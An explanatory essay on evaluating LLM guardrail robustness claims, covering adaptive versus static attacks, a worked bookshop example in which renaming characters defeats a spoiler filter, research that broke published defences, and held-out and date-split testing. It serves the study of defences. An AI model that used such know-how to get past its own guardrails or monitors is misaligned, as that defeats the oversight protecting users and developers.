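# How much confidence a guardrail or robustness claim deserves when attacks keep changing

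## What a robustness claim says and why new attacks undermine it

A guardrail is any measure meant to stop a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and automated assistants, from giving harmful help or taking harmful actions. It can be training that teaches the model to refuse certain requests, a classifier (a separate program that screens the model's inputs or outputs), or monitoring of the accounts that send requests. Developers test guardrails by attacking them, then publish a claim that the system resists attack, often with a percentage. How much confidence the claim deserves depends heavily on which attacks the testers used, and new attacks keep appearing.

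The attacks fall into two main kinds, depending on who the attacker is. In a jailbreak, the user words a request so that the model does what its guardrails should prevent. In a prompt injection, someone else hides instructions in material that the model reads for the user, such as a web page or an email, to make the model act against the user's wishes. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, add that jailbreaks are usually meant to produce content that could harm the public, and prompt injections to harm particular people, for instance by leaking their data or deleting their files.

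Suppose a bookshop runs an assistant that answers questions about novels but must never give away an ending. Its guardrail is a filter that blocks any reply in which a main character's name appears near a word such as "dies" or "marries". To test the filter, the shop takes 200 questions that drew endings out of last year's assistant, asks the new assistant each one once, and finds that two still reveal an ending. Those 200 questions are a static attack set, meaning they were collected before the test and not changed in response to the filter. Then a customer notices that the filter depends on names. She asks for the plot with every character renamed, and can now get the ending of any novel. This is an adaptive attack, meaning one designed or tuned against the particular defence it targets.

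Two successes in 200 questions give an attack success rate of 1%, but the rate depends on what the tester counts. If the 200 questions came from ten ways of asking, each applied to twenty novels, and both successes used the same way of asking, the success rate across ways of asking is 10%. The rate would also change if each question got fifty tries, or if a stricter grader (the person or model that decides whether a reply counts as a success) did not count broad hints. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, say jailbreak success depends on four things: the threat model (who attacks, with what aims, knowledge, access and means), the number of attempts allowed, the evaluator, and the setting of the defence. Published rates often differ in several of these at once. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that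 many conclusions about which system is safer rest on comparing unlike quantities.

### One break outweighs any number of failures

The second difficulty is logical, and better counting would not remove it. "This system resists attack" is a statement about every attack an opponent might make. One successful attack refutes it, but a thousand failed attacks do not prove it, because the next may be of a kind that nobody has tried. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call robustness a "negative goal" because the defender has to show that no attack works.

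In *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016), Cormac Herley, a security researcher at Microsoft, points out that observation can show that a computer system is insecure but not that it is secure, because the bad outcome may not have happened yet. He mentions that he has used a six-letter lowercase password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident. That record doesn't show that the password is secure, since perhaps nobody tried to guess it, but it also doesn't support the advice that he needed a longer one.

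Herley calls security claims unfalsifiable when they say that a measure is *necessary*, as in "without this you are not secure", though his paper's title can be misread as covering more. Refuting such a claim would require showing that a system without the measure is secure, which nobody can observe. A claim that a guardrail is *sufficient*, however, can be refuted by a single break. Most robustness claims are of this second kind, so they can be tested, but no test can finally confirm them.

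Herley's argument depends on the claim being open-ended. He notes that a prediction of a bad event becomes falsifiable once it names a time interval. A single break can refute a promise that no bad event will occur, with or without a time limit, but a time limit also lets observers confirm the promise if no break occurs. Observers can never confirm that "nobody will ever get an ending out of this assistant," but by Sunday they can tell whether "none of these twenty testers will get an ending out of it this week" was true. A proof can also establish a robustness claim, though only under its assumptions about what the attacker can do.

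### Three claims that sound alike

Much of the confusion over robustness comes from running together three claims that developers tend to express in the same words.

The claim "It blocked these attacks" describes a past result. The bookshop can make this claim about 198 questions, and no attack invented later will make it false. To support it, the bookshop needs only honest records and a sound grader. But the claim is of limited use, because few people care about those 198 questions for their own sake.

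The claim "It blocks attacks like these" is a generalisation, and it is the claim of most practical interest. To support it, a tester needs attacks that the developers did not have when they built the guardrail, and a explanation of what "like" means. A filter may treat attacks quite differently even when a tester considers them alike, as it does with the renamed-character question, which asks for the same thing as the other 200. Accuracy can be much lower on unseen prompts. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) measured 91.0% accuracy for one guardrail model on prompts from public benchmarks and 33.8% on unseen ones.

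A claim that a guardrail will block attacks not yet invented is a forecast of what other people will invent. Existing attacks are not a sample of future ones, and even ordinary drift is enough to make old test results out of date. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) presents ten months of time-stamped exchanges with language models, some benign and some jailbreaks, and a detector that keeps retraining as the jailbreaks change. After one month of human-labelled examples, the detector learned from its own labels and did as well as one trained on correct labels for the whole period. This is encouraging for a developer who intends to keep updating, but it is weaker evidence about opponents, because the exchanges were a fixed recording and nobody in it could react to the new detector. Retraining also changes the system, so last month's test results do not, strictly, apply to the current version.

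A headline such as "99% of attacks blocked" usually rests on evidence about the attacks that were tested, but readers usually take it as a forecast of how the guardrail will handle new ones. The bookshop's filter let through 1% of attacks in its test, then failed against the first customer who thought about how it worked. These results are compatible because the 1% figure describes only the attacks in the test.

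### Why ordinary test statistics mislead

A margin of error would not fix the shop's claim. Two successes in 200 tries give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.1% to 3.6%. If the 200 were a random sample, that interval would be valid for further questions from the same source. But the customer wrote her question after watching the filter at work and chose it because it gets through, so her own success rate may be close to 100%. A larger sample would narrow the interval without making it any more relevant to her.

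The difference between random failures and deliberate attacks matters even for a system that almost never fails. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails on one in a billion random inputs. A tester who tries a million random inputs has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure, so the results will almost certainly look the same as for a system that never fails. That failure rate may be good enough if failures happen only by chance, but an attacker can search for a failing input and then use it as often as they like.

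In mathematical terms, ordinary testing estimates an average, while security depends on a maximum. For image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories, Carlini and colleagues write one common measure of robustness as

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x':\,\mathcal{D}(x,x')<\epsilon} L\big(f(x'),y\big)\right]$$

Here $x$ is an ordinary picture and $y$ its correct label. The attacker may replace $x$ with any altered picture $x'$ that differs from it by less than $\epsilon$ on the distance measure $\mathcal{D}$. The loss $L$ measures how wrong the classifier $f$'s answer is. A tester can estimate the outer average, $\mathbb{E}$, from a few hundred or a few thousand pictures. The maximum inside the brackets is harder to compute because it ranges over everything the attacker is allowed to do. Computing it exactly is usually infeasible, so testers search for bad cases instead. The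 worst case they find is only a lower bound on the true maximum, which may be higher even when a search finds nothing.

If the shop worries mainly about bored customers who copy last year's tricks from a forum, the average success rate of those tricks is a useful estimate of its risk. The mistake is to use the same estimate for an opponent who is willing to spend an afternoon on the problem.

### The attacker knows the design

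A tester can follow cryptographers, who have long assumed that such an opponent knows how the system works. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs included in his rules for military ciphers that a system must not depend on secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without harm. Only the key, which users can easily change, has to stay secret. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, later shortened the rule to "the enemy knows the system".

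Carlini and colleagues apply Kerckhoffs's principle to machine learning. The tester should assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, and a defender who wants to keep something secret should be able to show that it is easy to replace if it leaks and that nobody can work it out by querying the system. A random choice that the system makes anew for each query meets both conditions. The bookshop's rule about names fails the second condition, because a patient customer can work it out by noticing which replies disappear.

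An attacker can know the design without having a copy of the model. Nasr and colleagues distinguish between attackers who have the model's internal parameters, those who can see the probabilities it assigns to possible outputs, and those who see only the finished text. Testers have to state which kind of attacker they assumed.

One objection is that most real attackers know much less than Kerckhoffs's principle supposes, and that secrecy slows them down. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, grant that layered and partly secret defences have clearly helped to protect users from harmful content, but they object that this secrecy keeps outsiders from testing the defences properly. Both points seem right. Secrecy may reduce the number of successful attacks this year, but the protection it gives shrinks as attackers learn, and a test that relied on it mostly measures how little the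 testers knew.

### The image-classifier defences of 2017 to 2020

Research on image classifiers provided hard evidence for these principles some years before chatbots were widely used. Researchers had found that tiny changes to a picture, often invisible to people, could make a classifier mislabel it. They called these altered pictures adversarial examples. Many groups published defences, and other groups then broke them with attacks designed for each one.

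*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) examined ten schemes for detecting altered pictures. One scheme trained a classifier of handwritten digits to put altered digits in an extra category, "adversarial". It caught 98.5% of attacks when the attacker did not know about the detector. Carlini and Wagner then ran the same attack algorithm directly on the defended classifier, so that the search took the extra category into account. The attack succeeded every time, with alterations only about 10% larger on average. Of the ten schemes, five added no robustness against attacks designed to evade them, three added a little, and two helped only on simple data.

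A year later, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from one leading conference, all said to withstand an attacker with full access. The standard attack at the time calculated the gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to push the classifier towards a mistake, took a small step in that direction, and repeated. Seven of the defences spoiled this calculation, so the attack could no longer find the pictures that fooled the classifier, even though they still existed. Athalye and colleagues substituted approximations for the spoiled parts and broke six of these defences completely and the seventh partly.

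One of the two remaining defences was a classifier trained on attacked pictures. It still classified 47% of attacked pictures correctly when the attacker could shift each pixel by up to about 3% of its range. That accuracy is modest, but the attacks did not invalidate its developers' claim of robustness to alterations of a stated size.

By 2020 nearly all new defence papers included adaptive attacks, up from almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues attacked thirteen recent defences using only well-known techniques, and reduced the robustness of every one to well below its published figure. The developers had often tested their defence with an attack designed for an earlier one, without adapting it. The results show that calling a test "adaptive" guarantees little, and that the effort and thought behind the attack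 matter more. They don't give a failure rate for defences in general, because Tramèr and colleagues picked the thirteen to illustrate different ideas.

### From pictures to text

The pattern has carried over to language models, where Nasr and colleagues broke twelve published defences in 2025. Rando and colleagues argue that the problem is harder for language models than for images, where researchers had still not solved it after a decade. With images, a limit on pixel changes at least gave everyone the same test. Text has no comparable limit, "harmful" has no formal definition, and people often find better attacks than any algorithm does. Developers also change their hosted models without notice, so two teams may be testing different systems.

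They also report the contrary view that newer models are demonstrably harder to attack than older ones. They reply that this is progress against the average attack, with very little against the worst one. That judgement dates from early 2025 and needs checking against later tests, but the distinction between average and worst attacks will remain valid, because a model can become much more resistant to what most people try while one determined group still gets through.

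Testing is still useful. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) compares security claims to scientific theories, which in Karl Popper's account improve when counterexamples refute them and lead to better ones. The bookshop can treat its customer's trick as a counterexample. It has to give up the claim "our assistant does not reveal endings", but it can still truthfully make the much narrower claim that the filter stopped 198 of 200 known questions, each tried once and none written with the filter in mind. With any robustness claim about a language model, the question is which limited claim the evidence supports.

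## Stating the claim so that it can be tested

Suppose the bookshop advertises that "our guardrail blocks 99% of jailbreaks", and the customer who renamed the characters complains that it didn't block hers. The shop can reply that she took too many tries, that she got only a hint of the ending, that she was using last month's version, or that it would normally have suspended her account by then. Any of these replies could be honest, because the advertisement didn't specify those conditions. A claim is testable when its author has said beforehand which result would refute it, and any condition left open can later serve as an excuse. Vagueness can also help an attacker who announces a "break" after getting a mild hint on the five-thousandth try.

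### The outcome and the system

A developer often starts from a usage policy, with a rule such as "users may not use the model for cyber attacks". No test of a guardrail can refute this rule, because it applies to users and remains in force when someone breaks it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, recommends in its *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (February 2025) turning such rules into requirements on the guardrail. In this example, the guardrail must prevent users from being able to carry out cyber attacks with the model, and a test can refute that claim by finding one user who succeeds.

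The requirement still needs a definition of success that graders can apply consistently. *NRT-Bench* (2026), a set of tests in which language models operate a simulated industrial plant, uses a strict definition under which an attack succeeds only if the plant loses one of its safety functions. The testers log alarms, blocked actions and functions that merely degrade, but don't count these as successes.

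Harmful information is harder to grade because answers can be partly useful. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a hypothetical developer could argue that its guardrails keep the risk of misuse low. Experts list harmful requests that represent the route to harm. Graders score each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means the answer is as helpful as the one the model gives with its guardrails off. If there are too many routes to list, the developer can choose tasks that are especially easy or close to legitimate work, on the reasoning that people who cannot get help with these probably cannot get help with the rest.

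A claim may also cover many requests at once. For example, a developer may say that nobody has found a universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that works on most harmful requests in a domain. Evaluators define the term differently. Anthropic worries most about methods that extract detailed and accurate information for the majority of questions in a domain, while Clymer and colleagues require a method to get the same response as unrestricted access would. A method that gets good answers to 60% of the questions would count under Anthropic's wording but probably not under Clymer and colleagues' definition.

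The claim must also name the system that the testers attacked. A product may combine refusal training, classifiers on inputs and outputs, identity checks and account bans, so testing the model alone does not show how robust the product is. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that current evaluations mostly cover safeguards on the model and leave out others, such as access controls and monitoring after release. It recommends a separate judgement for each major way of offering a model, since customers on different platforms may get different guardrails. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports that developers test guardrails both singly and together. Single tests locate the weak component, while combined tests can expose failures between components that each work properly.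 For example, the bookshop's assistant might answer well in Welsh while its filter works perfectly but only in English, so any ending revealed in Welsh would get through.

A result for the protected system can also mislead if nobody knows what the unprotected model could do. If the assistant never knew how fifty obscure novels end, testers will extract no endings, whether or not the filter works. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) argues for publishing results with and without the guardrails. It reviews leading companies' disclosures and finds that they rarely evaluate both versions.

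Finally, the claim needs a version and a date, which is awkward for a product that keeps changing. The hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues' paper retrains its model and classifiers every 24 hours on newly found jailbreaks. It could make a claim about a frozen version, which would be out of date the next day, or about the system together with its updates, which would then have to run during the test. Clymer and colleagues propose updating the system during the test every 24 hours or after every three requests a tester gets answered, whichever comes first. If updates were only daily, a tester who found a universal jailbreak could get the whole list of test requests answered before the first update, whereas the paper supposes that a real novice gains nothing from more than three answers a day.

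### The attacker and the attack budget

A testable robustness claim has to specify the kind of attacker the system resists. Clymer and colleagues define their attacker as a novice with little or no experience in the relevant field and less than $30,000, and they count only attempts that last more than two weeks. A claim based on that definition does not cover a well-funded laboratory. *NRT-Bench* also specifies the attacker's routes. One attacker is an outsider who can send notices and enquiries to the control room, and another controls an auxiliary AI agent that the operators may consult. The benchmark excludes physical access, genuine operator credentials and changes to the simulator's code. A successful attack by an excluded route would not refute a claim based on the benchmark, though a plant owner might reasonably consider the claim irrelevant after such an attack.

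Testers should design the test around their description of the attacker. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), which concerns models whose weights anyone can download, recommends stating explicitly how the description shapes the test and registering this in advance. If the assumed attacker already knows some of the steps in a harmful task, testers should supply those steps to the model. Otherwise the test may stop at a step the real attacker could have done without help. Similarly, one tester working in one session is likely to underestimate what an organised group could do.

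The claim also needs an attack budget, meaning the attempts, hours, compute or money a tester may use to find a break. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026), on the misuse of AI agents over long conversations, objects that the usual success rate ignores the resources an attack requires. It instead measures the probability of a jailbreak within $S_{\max}$ strategies of at most $T_{\max}$ turns each. With five strategies of ten turns, the attacker can send up to fifty messages.

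Simple arithmetic shows how much the budget matters. If every attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be

$$1-(1-0.01)^{100}\approx 63\%$$

A guardrail that blocks 99% of attempts could still fail against most people who try a hundred times, assuming each attempt is independent. Real attempts are not, so the success rate will be higher for attackers who learn from each refusal and lower for those who keep repeating a trick that doesn't work.

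### False positives

The bookshop could get a perfect result by making its filter block every reply. None of the 200 old questions would reveal an ending, the customer's renaming trick would fail, and no tester would succeed, whatever their budget or knowledge of the design. But the assistant would be useless, and any test that counts only successful attacks would still rank this filter above every filter that lets customers ask about books.

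The claim therefore has to limit the false positive rate, the share of harmless requests that the guardrail blocks. Most classifiers give each request a score and block those above a threshold, so a developer can trade one kind of error for the other by moving the threshold. *A Biosecurity Agent for Lifecycle LLM Biosecurity Alignment* (2025) writes the choice as

$$\min_{\lambda}\ \mathrm{JSR}(\lambda)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{FPR}(\lambda)\le\epsilon$$

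Here $\lambda$ is the threshold, JSR is the jailbreak success rate, FPR is the false positive rate, and $\epsilon$ is the highest false positive rate the developer will accept. Without the condition on the right, the best threshold would block everything.

Even with a small $\epsilon$, a guardrail may block far more harmless questions than attacks. If customers ask the shop's assistant a million questions a month and 100 of them are attempts to get an ending, a false positive rate of 1% means about 10,000 blocked harmless questions, or a hundred for every attack.

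The rate also depends on which harmless requests the tester uses. The shop's filter will rarely block a question about opening hours, but it may often block one about a father who dies in chapter one. An average over all customer questions would hide this, so the shop should report a separate rate for harmless questions about plots. GovAI recommends reporting false positives on harmless prompts alongside results by category of biological risk. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes a benchmark that measures how well models balance refusing dangerous biology questions with answering safe ones.

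Robustness and false positives must be measured on the same version of the system at the same settings. Otherwise, a developer could measure robustness with a strict threshold and false positives with a loose one, and no user would get both results at once. The false positive rate should also cover the whole system, because any layer can block harmless requests. If three layers each block a different 1% of harmless requests, the system blocks 3%.

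### The UK institute's five principles

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* makes the claim part of a five-step process, with a template of questions for developers to answer. The institute uses "safeguards" to mean guardrails against misuse.

1. State the requirements. The developer says what its safeguards must prevent, and preferably also which attackers it has in mind and what it assumes. This gives the later steps something to be right or wrong about.
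2. Set out a safeguards plan. The developer lists what it will use, under three headings. System safeguards stop people who have access from getting harmful behaviour out of the model, access safeguards keep such people out altogether, and maintenance safeguards keep the other two effective over time. Anthropic's plan, for instance, includes classifiers that block requests in real time and more powerful ones that look for jailbreaks afterwards. The list tells a tester what the whole system is, so that an untested part is visible as a gap. Developers may withhold commercially sensitive details from some readers.
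3. Document the evidence that the safeguards are sufficient. This can come from red teaming (people or programs trying to break the system), from fixed sets of prompts, or from automated attacks. The institute wants third parties either to gather evidence or to assess what the developer has gathered, which guards against a developer marking its own work.
4. Plan regular reassessment. New jailbreaks can undo a result that was sound on release day, so the developer commits itself to testing again and to improving its methods.
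5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are enough. The developer writes a justification that the safeguards meet the requirements and will go on meeting them, shows it to relevant third parties for criticism, and possibly publishes an edited version. This step ties the test results back to the requirement, and an outsider can then dispute the link between them.

The order of the steps matters because a developer who gathers evidence before stating a requirement can choose one that the evidence already meets. The institute's summary of the steps does not include a limit on false positives, so a developer should add one to the requirement.

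A developer could follow all five steps and still end with a claim that no test result could refute. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's framework, which provides for a report that matches each route to severe harm with the safeguards against it. This is the kind of document the second and third steps call for. An internal group then judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. From that phrase alone, an outsider can't tell which test result would have been insufficient.

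### The strongest attacker or a realistic one

The hardest item to specify is how much access the attacker gets. Suppose testers who have only the shop's chat window fail for a week. The filter may be good, or the testers may be bad at their job, and the result can't show which. If the shop gives them the filter's code, they will see the rule about names within minutes. If they still fail, poor testing is a less likely explanation. This is the main argument for testing under full access, and the image-classifier research supports it, since many of those defences looked strong until attackers took their design into account. A result under full access will also still hold if the design leaks.

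In principle, an attacker with full access can do anything an outsider can, so full access gives an upper bound on what an outsider could achieve. *NRT-Bench* uses full access as this upper bound and an outsider's access as the default. But the bound holds only when both attackers have the same skill and budget. An automated search with an hour's access to the model's internals may well miss something a persistent person would find in a month through the chat window.

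The argument for testing against a realistic attacker is that many guardrails work by slowing attacks down, and an attacker with a private copy of the system avoids the delay. Suppose the shop suspends an account for a day after every five blocked questions, and the customer needs forty blocked questions to work out the renaming trick. The eight suspensions turn an hour's work into more than a week's. If she can open a new account in five minutes, however, they add only forty minutes. A test with suspensions switched off would miss this difference, which may matter more to the shop than anything about the filter.

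Clymer and colleagues propose a way to account for bans without wasting the testers' time. When the system would have banned a tester on the main team, the evaluators tell the tester and add a penalty to the recorded time, but the tester keeps the account. A separate team estimates the penalty by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks, and experts adjust the estimate for illegal methods that testers can't use.

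They also warn that tests which assume too much in the attacker's favour risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies for nothing. If every available guardrail fails under full access, the test also doesn't help a developer choose between them.

Somebody has to decide what counts as a "realistic" attacker, and a developer has an interest in assuming a weak one. The word can also cover assumptions that favor the attacker. *GPT-Red* (2026), which trains an automated attacker to write prompt injections, describes its threat model as realistic. The attacker may alter only one tool response, such as a single search result, or a set of unprivileged files. But it sometimes sees everything the target model did after the attack, and often the probabilities the model gave to its own output. A person who plants instructions on a web page would rarely see either. The extra information makes the test harder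 for the model, which is not a flaw, but a reader could not have inferred this from the word "realistic".

When anyone can download a model's weights, the two choices are largely the same, because a realistic attacker has full access and can run the model without the developer's classifiers or account bans. For a hosted product, Clymer and colleagues combine the two. Their testers get roughly an outsider's access, but they are more skilled than the novice they represent and can try the harmful requests in any order, while a real novice would need the answers in sequence.

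A developer should run both tests if its budget allows. If a guardrail holds against an attacker with realistic access but fails against one with full access, its protection depends on something outsiders lack. The developer should state what that is and how long it expects outsiders to remain without it. A developer that can pay for only one test should use full access to test a claim that a method of defence is sound, or realistic access to test a claim about how well a product protects people this month.

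### Rewriting the 99% claim

The bookshop's advertisement can now become a claim about its hosted assistant and a realistic but well-informed attacker:

> From 2 to 29 November, twenty paid testers will attack version 4.2 of the assistant as customers use it. The filter and account suspensions will be on, and we will make no updates during the test. Each tester knows how the filter works, sees only the assistant's replies, and has up to 20 hours and 500 questions. No tester will get the assistant to reveal the endings of more than 5 of the 50 novels on our list. A reply reveals an ending if two of three readers who don't know the novel can tell from it what becomes of the main character, unless the tester supplied the ending. With the same version and settings, the assistant will block or refuse at most 1% of 2,000 harmless questions drawn at random from customer records, and at most 5% of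 300 harmless questions about plots.

The original sentence left all of this out:

| Left open in "blocks 99% of jailbreaks" | What the shop could have meant |
|---|---|
| 99% of which attacks | Last year's 200 questions, or everything customers might try |
| What counts as a success | A full ending, or a broad hint |
| Which system | The filter alone, or the filter with account suspensions |
| Who attacks | People copying old tricks, or someone who knows the rule about names |
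| The attack budget | One try per question, or hundreds |
| Harmless questions blocked | Almost none, or all of them |
| Version and date | Last year's assistant, or today's |

The new claim drops the percentage because "99% of jailbreaks" is meaningful only for a definite collection of jailbreaks, and the shop's only collection was its list of old questions. The claim now states a result that one tester can disprove by getting a sixth ending. With this filter, that would probably happen on the first afternoon, since the renaming trick works on any novel.

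The shop sets the limit of five endings by deciding how much harm it can tolerate. A developer guarding against weapons or serious crime would have to defend its limit in a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The shop has to write down its limits before testing starts, because afterwards it could choose them to fit the results. For example, if the first tester to get a sixth ending did so in the twenty-first hour, the shop could set the budget at 20 hours.

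## Testing with known attacks and with attacks held back

The bookshop's new claim depends on twenty paid testers, but the shop should keep its list of 200 old questions, because a static attack set is still useful. Whenever the shop edits its filter, it can rerun the list overnight as a regression test. If a question that the old filter blocked now gets through, the edit has probably broken something. The list also sets a minimum standard, since an assistant that gives away endings in reply to last year's questions isn't ready for customers. The shop can also use the list to compare two versions of the assistant, provided that the grader and the number of tries stay the same.

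A long list of attack prompts may contain very few different attacks. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), which evaluates detectors that look for jailbreaks in a model's internal activity, uses twelve published families of attack. All the prompts in one family made the same underlying request and differed mainly in the characters added at the end. The paper therefore combines that attack with 850 different harmful requests, to check whether the detectors had learned anything beyond that one request. The bookshop has a similar problem if its 200 questions are worded in only ten basic ways.

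### How a fixed set goes stale

Public attack sets are on the web, where developers collect training data, so a model may learn to refuse those exact sentences without learning to refuse the same request in other words. Developers also tune to a set, often without meaning to. If the shop tries twelve versions of its filter and keeps the one that scores best on the 200 questions, it has partly fitted the filter to those questions, even if it never trained a version on them. The usual guardrail benchmarks also stay largely fixed as new jailbreaks appear, according to *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026), a study of a guardrail in live service.

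All of this tends to make a guardrail look better than it is. Old attacks also become less effective. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes a test by MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks. The testers could not always reproduce the success rates reported in the attacks' original papers. This may be because some attacks were several years old and were first tested on models that were easier to break, but the original papers also defined success in different ways.

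A benchmark's age alone is a poor guide to whether it is still useful. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a study of sixty widely used AI benchmarks, not only safety ones. The top models' scores were too close to tell the models apart on 54.5% of the benchmarks more than five years old and on 42.9% of those less than two years old.

### Young's test of ten guardrail models

In a November 2025 study, Young measured how much guardrail models depend on familiar prompts. He gave ten publicly available models 1,445 prompts in 21 categories, each prompt once. About 1,300 came from published collections of jailbreaks and harmless conversations, and Young wrote 145 new ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the best overall accuracy, at 85.3%, but its accuracy on the new prompts fell to 33.8%. The accuracy of IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell by only 6.5 points.

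"Novel" here means that the prompts did not come from a public collection. They also differ in style: many put a request in a professional setting, such as research or a corporate security check, while many of the public prompts are openly harmful or use well-known role-play. Young accepts that he cannot prove the models had trained on the public prompts, and that the difference in style could explain the gap instead. It is also debatable whether some of the novel prompts are attacks. One of his examples is a question about which security mechanisms protect against social engineering (tricking people into giving access or information), and many companies would want a guardrail to allow it.

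The mix of prompts also distorts the accuracy figures, because about 500 of the public prompts are harmless but only 10 of the novel ones are. A guardrail that lets almost everything through will therefore score much better on the public set, even if it catches the same share of attacks in both. The last column below shows how much each model's accuracy would drop from this difference alone, if the model had classified harmful and harmless prompts correctly at its overall rate for each type in both sets.

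| Guardrail model | Accuracy on public prompts | Accuracy on novel prompts | Drop in points | Drop expected from the mix alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 57.2 | about 3 |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 45.6 | about 4 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 26.2 | about 24 |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 9.9 | about 2 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 6.5 | about 5 |

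The mix of prompts could account for nearly all of LlamaGuard-3-8B's drop but hardly any of Qwen3Guard's. Qwen3Guard caught roughly nine in ten of the harmful public prompts and about a third of the harmful novel ones. The Granite model caught about half of the harmful prompts in both sets, so its small drop mostly reflects a low starting point. It still caught more of the novel attacks than Qwen3Guard, and Young suggests it may be the better choice where new attacks are likely. However, it mishandled about a third of the harmless prompts, compared with 9% for Qwen3Guard. In 11.1% of cases, it replied to the prompt as a chatbot would instead of classifying it.

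The study shows that such a fall can happen, but it can't predict how many points guardrails in general will lose. The novel set is small, with a margin of error of about 8 points, and Young wrote it using styles he expected to work. All the prompts were single messages in English, and he tested no commercial services.

### Three ways to imitate future attacks

A tester who can't write good new attacks can hide some of the existing ones from the developer until the test. How much these held-out attacks reveal depends on how the tester chooses them.

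The easiest method is to hold back prompts at random. The bookshop could set aside 40 of its 200 questions and build the filter with the other 160. But nearly every way of asking would appear in both groups, so the filter could pass the test by recognising familiar wording.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much this kind of test overstates a detector's accuracy. He combined 18 datasets of attacks and harmless text, about 105,000 prompts, and trained classifiers to tell the two apart using a language model's internal activity. His measure, AUC, is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. One classifier's AUC was 0.996 when he split the prompts at random, but 0.912 when he held back a whole dataset at a time. This means it ranked about one pair in 250 wrongly in the first test and about one in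 11 in the second.

The classifiers had partly learned to recognise where a prompt came from. Most of the datasets contained only attacks or only harmless text, so a classifier could do well by learning, for instance, that anything formatted like a company email is harmless. When Fomin trained another classifier to identify which dataset a prompt came from, it was right 96.6% of the time. He tried several standard remedies, but none closed the gap.

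Holding back a whole kind of attack makes the test harder for a guardrail. The shop might withhold two of its ten ways of asking, and to catch them the filter would have to pick up something that all requests for endings share. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) describes a defence trained on five attacks that wrap a harmful request in a misleading frame without changing it. The test added seven unseen attacks, one that wraps the request and six that rewrite it. These cover fewer than seven kinds, because five of the six rewriting attacks are versions of the same persuasion technique.

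The held-out attacks should also come from held-out sources. Fomin notes that an earlier study held back types of attack but drew its training and test prompts from the same datasets, so cues about each prompt's source remained. The test set also needs enough harmless prompts to measure false positives. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) holds back five entire sources, but 97% of the prompts in that test set are jailbreaks.

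A tester who holds back one kind of attack has to choose which one. A date split removes that choice, because the developer trains on everything from before a date and the tester uses everything from after it. This test is usually harder, since nobody can pick a mild change, and the attacks, harmful requests and harmless traffic can all change together. It is also closest to the situation of a developer who releases a guardrail today. But if attacks change slowly, a date split may be easier for a detector than an unseen kind of attack.

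### What a date split found, and what it missed

*JailbreaksOverTime* covers 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month and never updated missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at the start and 5.5% nine months later. Over the whole period it missed 4.2%, at a false positive rate of 0.1%. With weekly retraining on its own labels, it missed only 0.3%, but this depended on having enough human labels at the start. When the detector started with one week of human labels instead of a month, it missed 2.7% even at a looser false positive rate of 0.3%, while a detector retrained on correct labels missed 0.2%.

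The researchers then tried two automated attacks that were not in the data. Among the prompts that drew harmful output from the model, the retraining detector caught 10% for one attack and 14% for the other. A separate monitor caught 51% and 79%. It attaches a suspected jailbreak to other harmful requests and checks whether the model answers those too, so it doesn't rely on earlier examples with similar wording.

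One of the two attacks, GCG, uses a computer search to find strings of characters that weaken a model's refusals. Its inventors published it in July 2023, in the middle of the period covered, but the dataset consists of jailbreaks that people wrote by hand, so GCG isn't in it. A date split can include only attacks that people used and others collected.

The dates also call for caution because about 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks are reconstructions. The researchers drew them at random from 76 templates on a website where users shared jailbreaks, favouring templates whose votes were high or rising fast. The measured drift therefore depends partly on their model of how jailbreaks spread, and a template from the training month can reappear in a later test. The detector's underlying language model was also released in 2024, so its general training may have included jailbreaks from the supposedly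 unseen months.

Even with perfect records, a date split doesn't show how people would react to the new guardrail. If the bookshop built its filter from last year's questions up to June and tested it on those from July onwards, none of the later writers would have had a reason to rename the characters, because the filter that looks for names didn't exist yet.

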